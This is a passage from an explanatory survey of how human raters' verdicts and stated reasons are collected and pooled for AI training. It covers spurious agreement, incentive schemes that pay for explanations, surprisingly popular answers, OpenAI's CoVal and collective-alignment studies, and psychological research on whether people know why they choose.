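Mongin's argument applies to someone who has to decide on behalf of a group and needs reasons for the decision. In Mongin's view, a preference is not itself a reason, so if the decision is to rest only on what the members think, its reasons have to come from theirs. When the members' reasons conflict, as the two raters' do, the decision-maker can't adopt them all and needs some further principle to choose between them. The agreement therefore doesn't count for or against the option. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the gentlemen's agreement to duel doesn't give society a reason to approve of the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

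Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. In one example, everyone in a poor country knows that a new bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group welcomes the end of the traditional way of life and regrets the convenience, while another feels the opposite. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets, so both want the bridge. Mongin holds that this agreement is spurious too.

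This extension is less convincing because nobody in the example is mistaken. Both groups get an outcome they prefer on balance, and refusing to build the bridge would disappoint everyone.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong. They object to trades based on incompatible beliefs, which suggest that at least one person is mistaken. Their test is whether some shared belief could justify everyone's choice. The bridge passes, but the town plan fails because rater 1 should choose option A only if the probability of *E* is above two-thirds, and rater 2 only if it is below one-third.

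Another objection is that whether people share a reason depends on how one describes it. Raters 1 and 2 could both say they chose A because it would help the better side, but when described in more detail, their reasons are opposites. If reasons are described in enough detail, hardly any two people share one, and almost all agreement would look spurious. Mongin concedes that the diagnosis depends on the description. He responds by using the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person's only reasons are their probabilities and values.

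Another objection is that, in a democracy, something all citizens vote for may be legitimate whatever their motives. Mongin largely accepts this because he regards a political decision as different from a preference. The objection is weaker for verdicts in AI training, since paid raters usually judge answers on behalf of other people.

Agreement on beliefs can itself be misleading. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 10% white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black and gives a probability of 10%. An observer who knows the setup can infer from those answers that both drew white, so the total is two and the probability is 100%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024)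 discusses such cases, known as complementary ignorance, as a problem for the condition Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2004, which relies on shared probabilities.

Different reasons make an agreement more convincing when they are compatible, as with the four raters who each verified a different claim in an answer.

### Settling cases without settling principles

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) gives a more favorable account of agreement without shared foundations. Judges often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to a more specific question. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show respect for one another.

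Suppose three raters reject an answer that explains how to read a partner's private messages. One objects that it violates a right, another that it would cause harm, and the third that it breaks a religious duty. If the developer required them to agree on a moral theory, they might never produce a verdict. The philosopher John Rawls made a related argument about constitutions, and called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. As Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains, Catholics and secular humanists could support the same basic principles for different reasons.

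This agreement is more stable than the one about the town plan. If the three raters explained their reasons to each other, they could all still reject the answer, because none of their reasons depends on a prediction that another rater thinks is false. The two raters in the town plan example would learn that they expected opposite effects, so at least one of them must be wrong.

People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example. Similarly, raters can agree with instructions to favor "helpful" responses while disagreeing about which responses are helpful.

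However, Sunstein's defense doesn't fully apply to AI training, because his judges agree on at least a narrow explanation, while a rater's verdict usually comes with none. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters with judges and argue that choosing one response over another hides both the rationale and how the rater balanced competing principles. The choice also gives little guidance on how to judge a differently worded response.

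Decisions also spread differently. Buyl and colleagues note that legal precedents develop gradually through individual cases, which leaves time for review and correction, while a deployed model can repeat a judgment across millions of conversations. The three raters who rejected the answer about private messages might disagree about a parent who wants to check a young child's phone. Judges can leave that question for a later case, but a reward model has to score an answer to it immediately.

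### How often the same label rests on different reasoning

Some of the best evidence about people reaching the same verdict for different reasons comes from a simpler task, natural language inference. Annotators read two short texts and decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). In some datasets, they also explain their choice.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two such datasets. LiveNLI has 1,404 explanations for 122 items, and VariErr has 1,933 explanations for 500 items. A trained coder sorted each explanation into one of eight categories, such as the meaning of words, background knowledge or the absence of information. A second coder checked 100 explanations from each dataset, and agreement between the two was about 0.8 after correcting for chance.

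The researchers then compared four annotators from each dataset who had judged the same items. When all four chose the same label, two annotators' explanations fell into different categories of reasoning 24% of the time in VariErr and 38% of the time in LiveNLI. When the annotators used all three labels, the categories differed 50% of the time in VariErr and 46% in LiveNLI. In LiveNLI, annotators' reasoning was only slightly more similar when their labels were unanimous than when they were most divided, though the unanimous group contained just 25 items.

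After correcting for chance, annotators who gave the same type of explanation agreed on the label more often than annotators who gave the same label agreed on the type of explanation.

In the first text of one LiveNLI item, an author has hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. The second text claims that those hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four annotators chose "contradiction". One reasoned that someone who writes about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic hunches. Another thought that the author had provided evidence for them. The third wrote only that the text never called the hunches unrealistic. The fourth annotator also pointed to missing information, but chose "neutral".

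The percentages don't show how often the reasons were incompatible, since one annotator may rely on the meaning of a word and another on background knowledge, and both can be right. The categories can also hide differences. The coder put the first two explanations of the hunches in the same category, although one relies on the author's expertise and the other on evidence. Some mismatches may be coding errors. Judgments about short texts may also differ from judgments about long chatbot answers.

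## Rewarding people for explaining their beliefs

When a question has a true answer, explanations can show how much evidence people share. For the four people who each gave a 70% chance that an answer about a medicine was accurate, the right pooled figure could be anywhere from 70% to 97%, depending on how much their evidence overlapped.

### Evidence that overlaps

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models the cases in between. Each person's evidence comes in separate pieces, and several people may hold the same piece. The pieces are independent given the true answer, so a person's pieces add up on the log-odds scale.

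Suppose Ana and Ben start from even odds and check whether an answer is accurate. Both have read the same article. Ana has also looked at the package label, and Ben has asked a pharmacist. Here are two situations that produce the same two reports:

| | Article | Label (Ana) | Pharmacist (Ben) | Ana's log-odds | Ben's log-odds | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
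| Mostly separate evidence | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

If Ana and Ben report only their beliefs, nobody can tell which total is right. If they also explain their reasons, a third person can count the article once and add the other two pieces of evidence.

The general model's two main quantities are the signal strength *s*, which is the average amount one person's evidence moves the log-odds toward the truth, and the overlap ρ, which is the average share of one person's evidence that another given person also holds. When *t* people report only beliefs, the best method adds up the log-odds from each person's evidence and multiplies the sum by 1/(1 + (*t* − 1)ρ). For Ana and Ben with ρ = 0.5, this multiplier is 2/3 and the result is 1.4, which falls between the two correct totals.

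From an even prior, the expected log-odds in favor of the truth are then *ts*/(1 + (*t* − 1)ρ). As more people report, this approaches a ceiling of *s*/ρ, because extra reports can't average away errors in shared evidence.

With explanations, each person can add only what is new. The first person contributes *s* on average and the second (1 − ρ)*s*. Each later contribution is (1 − ρ)^α times the one before, where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast new evidence runs out. If α is close to 0, people mostly share one common stock of evidence, and each newcomer still brings almost as much new material as the last. If α is 1, new evidence runs out quickly. The expected total is:

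*s* · [1 + (1 − ρ) · (1 − (1 − ρ)^(α(*t* − 1))) / (1 − (1 − ρ)^α)]

With ρ = 0.5, *s* = 1 and an even prior, the formulas give these expected log-odds:

| Number of people | Beliefs only | With explanations, α = 1 | With explanations, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

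For ten people, explanations raise the expected log-odds from 1.82 to 2.63 when α is 0.5 (equivalent to probabilities of about 86% and 93%). When α is 1, explanations don't raise the limit, but the group gets close to it with far fewer people. Five people who explain their beliefs do as well as 31 who only report them.

Explanations add nothing when ρ, the overlap in people's evidence, is 0 or 1. If ρ is 0, all the evidence is separate and the group can add it up. If ρ is 1, everyone has the same evidence and one report is enough.

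These figures could understate or overstate the benefit of explanations in practice. The beliefs-only column assumes that people know exactly how much their evidence overlaps on average and combine the reports perfectly, which real groups don't. But the model also assumes that an explanation reveals every shared piece of evidence and that readers never misunderstand it. The model covers only double counting and assumes nobody reasons badly, so it leaves out the benefit of exposing mistakes such as relying on a study that doesn't exist.

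### Evidence that matters in combination

Explanations may be worth more when pieces of evidence complement each other. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example in which a hypothesis and two rival explanations each start with a probability of one third. One expert has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second. Each expert gives the hypothesis a probability of one half, but their combined evidence proves it.

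If the experts exchange only probabilities, the result depends on what they assume about each other. They reach certainty if they assume they ruled out different rivals, stay at one half if they assume they ruled out the same one, and settle at about 0.69 if they consider every degree of overlap equally likely.

Osipov and Osipov also describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each trader's information stayed private, the market failed to pool it in half the cases. When all the information was public, the final price matched the correct probability every time. The researchers supplied the information, so the experiment shows the value of sharing evidence but not whether people would choose to share it.

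Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market with a public chat. A random draw settles the market as "yes" with probability equal to the final price. The organiser invites people to trade as if the truth would settle it, and to post their evidence. If everyone expects the others to do this, someone with new evidence can profit by trading before posting it, because the post moves the price. Osipov and Osipov assume that readers can verify true evidence and will ignore everything else.

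### Paying for explanations

Writing an explanation takes effort, and an ordinary prediction market pays only for the resulting change in price. The payment scheme in *Tell Me Why* therefore adds a supervisor, who reads the reports:

1. Experts arrive one at a time and see all earlier reports and the supervisor's current probability.
2. Each expert reports a probability and may add an explanation.
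3. The supervisor updates her own probability and publishes it.
4. Once the outcome is known, each expert receives the improvement in the supervisor's logarithmic score after that expert's report, multiplied by the stakes.
5. The supervisor receives a payment based on the accuracy of all the probabilities she published.

Suppose the stakes are $100 and the supervisor's probability is 0.60. An expert who believes 0.75 can expect to earn about $4.99 by moving the supervisor to that figure. If explaining her belief takes effort she values at $3, she does better to send only the number, because a supervisor who trusts her will adopt it either way.

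The supervisor wants explanations because they help later experts avoid double counting, which raises her own expected payment. She therefore commits in advance to leaving her probability unchanged after any report without an explanation. An expert then earns nothing for reporting only a number, and about $1.99, after the cost of effort, for also explaining it.

This works only if the supervisor can't go back on the commitment. Once an honest expert has sent a number without an explanation, the supervisor would earn more by using it, and experts who foresee this have no reason to explain. An AI supervisor might help, since the operator could program it to ignore unexplained reports. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest language models for the role because these models analyse and summarise text well and wouldn't need payment.

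Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest beliefs and honest explanations form an equilibrium if the stakes are high enough to cover the effort. The guarantee is weaker for explanations than for beliefs. An expert who lied about her belief would lower her expected payment, but she could give any explanation that fits her belief and earn the same amount. For example, she could present an article that everyone has read as her own discovery. To address this, the researchers propose paying experts partly for the supervisor's later accuracy, since a false account of what is new would mislead the people who come afterwards.

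The stakes must also rise as each person adds less new evidence. In the case with α = 0.5, the tenth person adds only a sixteenth as much new evidence as the second, but may take just as long to write it down.

For questions that no event will settle, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version in which the operator's final probability replaces the outcome, as in a self-resolving market. They expect misleading explanations to be hard to sustain, because later experts can correct them. They report no experiments and call experimental validation a natural next step.

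### Evidence markets

The supervisor's rule would give no influence to a rater who has good judgment but can't put it into words. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) is more flexible, allowing traders to submit a belief, evidence or both.

The design modifies the logarithmic market described earlier by lowering *b*, which sets the size of the stakes, as the quality of the collected evidence rises. A trader receives *b*₂ · ln *q*₂ − *b*₁ · ln *q*₁, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of the actual outcome before and after the trade, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values of *b* before and after it.

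Suppose the probability is 0.5 and a trader submits evidence that lowers *b* from $100 to $90. If she leaves the probability alone, she earns 10 · ln 2, or $6.93, whatever the outcome. At a probability of 0.9, the same contribution would earn $3.25 on average if that probability is right. The market therefore pays most for evidence when the question is most uncertain, and people can contribute without risking money.

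Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the market, a trader does best by reporting her true belief and submitting all her evidence. The operator's possible loss is limited, as in the ordinary logarithmic market. They assume evidence is free to obtain and consider one trade at a time, so the proof doesn't show whether a trader might gain by holding evidence back for later.

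Hossain and colleagues also show how to run the market with contracts, but evidence can then move the price in the wrong direction. If traders have bought about 40.5 "yes" contracts and *b* is $100, the price of "yes" is 0.60. Evidence that lowers *b* to $90 raises the price to 0.61, even if the evidence counts against the event. Someone then has to trade to correct the price.

### Betting on which language model is better

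An evidence market can also settle itself from the evidence it collects. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, people bet on which language model is better at a particular task. The evidence consists of test questions with answers:

1. Traders bet on the models and submit questions.
2. The market closes when it has collected a set number of questions, *K*.
3. The operator calculates the share of questions that each model answered correctly.
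4. A lottery picks the winner, and models with higher scores have better chances.

The lottery limits how much a trader who has bet on a model can gain by withholding questions that the model fails. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the lottery. With two models, withholding *m* questions can change a trader's estimate of either model's chance of winning by at most *m*/(2 × *K* × temperature).

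Suppose the market collects 200 questions, and model A gets 70% right while model B gets 60%. At a temperature of 0.1, A wins the lottery 73% of the time, and the limit for a trader with ten questions is 25 percentage points. At a temperature of 1, the limit falls to 2.5 points, but A's chance of winning falls to 52%. Hossain and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature makes the possible gain from withholding evidence as small as the operator likes. But the operator then learns little from the price about how much better A is. They answer that the operator can compare the models' scores directly, which makes the collected questions more useful than the price.

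Those questions may not represent the task well. Under the suggested quality measure, a question's value is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right, or zero if none does. With five models, a question that only one can answer is worth 4, and one that all five can answer is worth 0. Traders would look for questions that some models get right and others get wrong, and these could differ a lot from what users normally ask.

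### Who checks the evidence

All of these guarantees assume that the quality measure can detect irrelevant, false and duplicate evidence. Hossain and colleagues propose having an AI judge check the evidence rather than other traders, who would tend to approve evidence that helps their own bets. Anyone who thinks the judge has made a mistake can stake money on a challenge and write a counterargument. If the judge changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

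This procedure has not been proven reliable, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure. The risk may be greatest for the most valuable questions, because if most language models get a question wrong, the AI judge may get it wrong too and reject a correct answer.

For markets that an outside event settles, the paper suggests measuring quality by how far new evidence moves the judge's probabilities. A persuasive falsehood could then earn as much as a true finding. A wrong decision does less damage in these markets than in a market that settles itself, because it can waste money but can't change who wins the bet. The paper reports no experiment or live market, so it is unknown how well the judge would cope with people trying to fool it for money.

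### Asking people to predict other people's answers

It takes less work to ask each person for one extra number than for an explanation. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) developed a method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that asks people to answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. It then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

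In one example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city in the state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outvoted. "Yes" got fewer votes than people had predicted, so the method correctly picked "no".

Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues show this with two questions in a mathematical model, named after Philadelphia and Columbia, the capital of South Carolina:

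| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so no rule that uses only those figures can get both right, but the predictions differ. With enough ideal respondents, the method always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence, although that answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

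Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, most of the predicted splits were close to even, so the method had little chance to overturn a majority.

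The artwork study shows how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each tends to guess low when a work is unfamiliar. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect classified a work as expensive when about a quarter of the panel, instead of half, voted that way.

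For numerical estimates, Palley and Soll (2019) proposed a similar method called pivoting in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*. People give their own estimate and predict the average of everyone else's. The simplest version takes the average estimate and adds the amount by which it exceeds the average prediction.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Everyone sees the same set of flips, of which 40% are heads, and each person also sees an equally large private set. In a big group, the average estimate is 50%. People expect others' private flips to look partly like the shared ones, so on average they predict that the group's average estimate will be 45%. Pivoting gives 50 + (50 − 45) = 55%, which is closer to the truth. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling the correction, which gives the true 60% here.

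Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. Simple pivoting had a lower typical error than the plain average in all of them. It reduced the error by 29% in coin experiments like the one above, about 7% for grocery prices and less than 2% for basketball games. The doubled correction had the lowest error of all the methods in eight of the twelve experiments.

A developer could try the surprisingly popular method when raters judge which of two answers about ibuprofen is more accurate. If six out of ten raters choose answer A, but the ten predicted on average that 75% would, B is surprisingly popular. Ten raters are too few for this to mean much, because even if 75% of all raters favored A, a panel of ten would give it six or fewer votes about 22% of the time. Raters could also manipulate the result by understating how many others will choose their favorite. Prelec and colleagues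 suggest discouraging this by paying people for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than predicted.

If the raters chose by taste, B's surprising popularity would show only that they had misjudged one another's tastes. Reasons that express values raise different problems.

A surprisingly popular answer, like a market price, doesn't come with the evidence for it, so nobody could check that evidence or use it to correct an answer about a similar painkiller.

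## Collecting raters' written reasons

On questions of value or taste, no later event shows whose explanation was right, so a developer can't reward people for explanations that improve a forecast. A written reason can still show which standard a rater applied. In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset that records these standards alongside verdicts. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge answers to prompts on contested subjects, including universal basic income, polygyny in rural Senegal and a manager's wish to avoid hiring women.

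### Criteria from the crowd

Participants saw up to 20 prompts each and worked through every prompt in the same order:

1. They ranked four answers.
2. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do this, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared.
3. If they wished, they wrote criteria of their own and rated those too. Nobody else rated these.

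AI classifiers then removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or not criteria, such as "I like this". That left 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria, or roughly 15 per prompt.

The criteria sometimes conflict. The Senegal prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny. One criterion was that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings.

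A criterion is still only part of a reason. Someone who wants a chatbot to give arguments on both sides of universal basic income may think the evidence is mixed, or may think a chatbot should never influence political opinions. A decisive new study would change their mind about the right answer only if they held the first view. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's responses.

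### Pooling the criteria

The researchers released two versions of the dataset. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria and their ratings. To score an answer, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Here is how that works for four invented criteria:

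| Criterion | Ratings | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a clear side | Eight people +8, eight people −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mention the history of the idea | Sixteen people 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cite real trials | Sixteen people +5 | 5 | 10 |
| One participant's own suggestion | One person +10 | 10 | 10 |

A criterion that divides people and one that nobody cares about get the same score, even though their ratings differ. One enthusiastic author also has as much influence on the score as sixteen people with moderate views.

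CoVal-core narrows the criteria further. An AI model, with human review, rewrites them all in positive form and merges those with the same meaning. It then selects up to four criteria that don't conflict with one another and have the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts end up with four. The core version for the Senegal prompt leaves out both the criterion against religious commentary and the one in favor of Islamic context. On the hiring prompt, people had favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, but the core version includes neither.

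Researchers who collect reasons therefore still need an aggregation rule. The rule combines criteria instead of verdicts, and it can discard minority views just as a majority label does. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants, but they also published the full version, so other researchers can see what the core version leaves out and combine the criteria differently.

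Explicit criteria also make a score easier to question. One prompt came from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The thinking version of GPT-5 scored higher than the chat version, partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. A developer who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge this can delete the criterion and check whether the models' ranking changes, which isn't possible with a reward model that outputs only one number.

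### How well the criteria predict new rankings

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. Each person ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. One answer was the original favorite. The other two were an AI model's revisions of it, one meant to meet more of the crowd's criteria and the other to be generally clearer and more helpful.

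When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This was true for both versions of the dataset and for both old and new participants. Hitzig and colleagues plot this rate against how often two raters agreed, but they don't give a number for that agreement in the text.

Accuracy should be judged against how often raters agree with each other, because no single score can match every rater when raters disagree. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70% of raters prefer the same one. Two randomly chosen raters then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and even a perfect prediction of the majority matches an individual rater only 70% of the time. An accuracy of just over 60% would be respectable here, but unimpressive if raters nearly always agreed.

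Predicting the crowd's average ranking is easier. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way the crowd did, and the core version ordered 76% the same way. The researchers conclude that the core version preserves most of the signal. But an average ranking leaves out most of what minorities think, so this test can't detect the loss of their criteria.

The results were weaker on the original answers, where the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%, compared with 50% by chance. This is surprising because the same people had written the criteria after seeing those answers, which should have made prediction easier. The researchers caution against comparing the two studies, since the answers differed. The weaker results may be because the original answers expressed different viewpoints, while the later ones were revisions of a single answer. If so, the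 criteria work better for identifying a more complete answer than for predicting which viewpoint people will prefer.

Hitzig and colleagues also don't compare the scores with those of a reward model trained only on the rankings. The study therefore shows that the criteria contain information about preferences, but not that they add to what the rankings already provide.

### What OpenAI did with the public's views

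The criteria came from a broader project to compare public opinion with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), participants also explained their rankings of answers in writing, in their own language if they preferred. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'.

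People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People could have preferred the same answers for reasons other than the Model Spec's principles, so the 80% doesn't show that they endorse those principles. OpenAI also notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

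The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the text, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the data and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Neither method included asking participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

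OpenAI then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the main decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the politician, party or campaign | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular groups or people | Not adopted | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
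| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

Many participants had supported the two proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt. OpenAI objected to tailored political content because of its effect across millions of conversations, which participants could not see when they judged one answer at a time. That is a legitimate reason to overrule them, but it means the public's reasons informed the decision without settling it. As of September 2026, the erotica option still had no launch date after repeated delays, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

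### Inferring reasons from verdicts

If a developer has many verdicts from each rater, it may be possible to work out their standards without asking. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, prefer this approach because written explanations cost more and may not describe how people really decide. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI model lists the safety-related things that appear in a collection of conversations. After merging similar items, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
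2. Software marks which concepts are present in each conversation.
3. For each rater, the researchers fit a simple rule that predicts "unsafe" labels from the concepts. A rule might call a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.
4. They compare the rules to see where raters differ.

The rules matched between 71% and 91% of new labels, depending on the dataset and the rater. The labels either came from AI models or were published with each dataset. In another test, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules correctly showed which rater had received which instruction.

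The researchers then studied 123 people who had each rated the same 350 conversations. Some people's rules depended on whether the user behaved harmfully, although the instructions asked only whether the chatbot's response was safe. Others considered a response unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task, and the other two as gaps in the safety policy.

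These rules offer useful clues about why raters disagree, but they don't establish the reason. A rater who penalises harmful behavior by the user may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and decided that the whole conversation matters. The researchers say that the method shows what raters disagree about, but not why. The method also assumes that nothing in a text can make it safer. If a rater accepts an answer about ibuprofen because it recommends asking a pharmacist, the rule can represent this only if "gives no referral" is on the list of concepts.

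### Learning how one person explains

Another approach is to train a model on one rater's verdicts and explanations together. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, first checked whether people explain their judgments consistently. They used VariErr, the dataset described earlier in which four annotators judged whether one text implies another. After reducing the influence of the texts, they trained a classifier to identify the annotator from a label and its explanation. It was right about 57% of the time from a single example and 96% from a group of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

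They then trained a small language model to imitate each annotator. It first learned from that annotator's labels and explanations, then learned to prefer the annotator's explanation to one that someone else had written for the same text and label. Because the labels match, this second stage relies on differences between the explanations, which a developer loses by keeping only the labels.

The second stage of training had a modest benefit, making the explanations slightly more recognisable without improving the predicted labels. With one of the two models tested on VariErr, the predicted label matched the annotator's 64% of the time after the first stage and 63% after the second. A separate AI judge, shown the four annotators' real responses, picked the right one as the closest match to the model's output 30% of the time after the first stage and 33% after the second.

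The experiments covered only two datasets with four annotators each, and required hundreds of explained judgments per person. Annotators are also identifiable partly by their writing style, such as the length of their explanations and how often they use words like "might", and a consistent style of explanation doesn't prove that the explanations are true.

### Do people know why they chose?

Psychologists have raised a serious objection to relying on people's explanations of their own choices. They argue that people often don't know what caused a choice, that they will give a reason anyway, and that having to give one can make the choice worse. If all three claims are true, a developer who asks for explanations pays extra for ones that misstate why raters reached their verdicts, and may also make the verdicts worse.

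The classic evidence for the first claim comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who reviewed a series of experiments in 1977. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by supposed differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behavior often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation, which suggests that both groups were drawing on common sense.

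Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, supports the second claim. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between 33% and 50% of reversals in their survey answers.

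Wu (2026) ran the same kind of test on AI preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 switches. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

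The setup made switches easy to miss. The justification page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Many probably had no strong preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some participants who reported nothing wrong still wrote justifications that referred to the answer they had originally chosen. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches.

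A 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler supports the third claim. Students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. In a 1993 study, students who had to think about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Wilson's explanation is that people who analyse their reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them.

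### What a stated reason is still good for

The objection is strongest when a developer wants to know what caused a particular verdict, but developers often need reasons for other purposes. If a rater writes that answer A leaves out the interaction between ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs, a pharmacist can check whether that is true and whether it matters. The comment is useful even if the rater chose B for its gentle tone. CoVal's criteria also describe what people want a model to do in future, and the researchers could test them against new rankings without assuming that the criteria had caused the earlier ones.

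The stockings are also an extreme case, because there was no real difference between them for anyone to report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's explanations can be accurate when the true cause is noticeable and seems a plausible reason. A dangerous dose in an answer is more noticeable, and a more plausible reason for a rating, than the answer's position on the screen.

Explaining a judgment doesn't always make it worse. In 2016 Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues asked crowd workers whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who had to copy out a passage supporting their answer gave better judgments than those who didn't. This result may differ from the jam experiment's because looking for a supporting passage directs attention to what the task is about, while describing a taste can direct attention away from it.

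As a precaution, a developer can record the verdict before asking for the reason, as CoVal did with its rankings, and keep both answers on the screen while the rater writes. Even then, raters who know they will have to explain their verdicts may start choosing whichever answer is easiest to defend.

Raters' written reasons are most useful when a judgment rests on evidence or an explicit standard, and less useful when it rests on taste. Zhang and colleagues found that length, format and other matters of style were the most common source of disagreement in their data. If a rater says that an answer was "too long", the developer should test whether that person chooses shorter answers elsewhere.

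### Letting raters see each other's judgments

Written reasons can also help other raters, but sharing them can make the raters' judgments less independent. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

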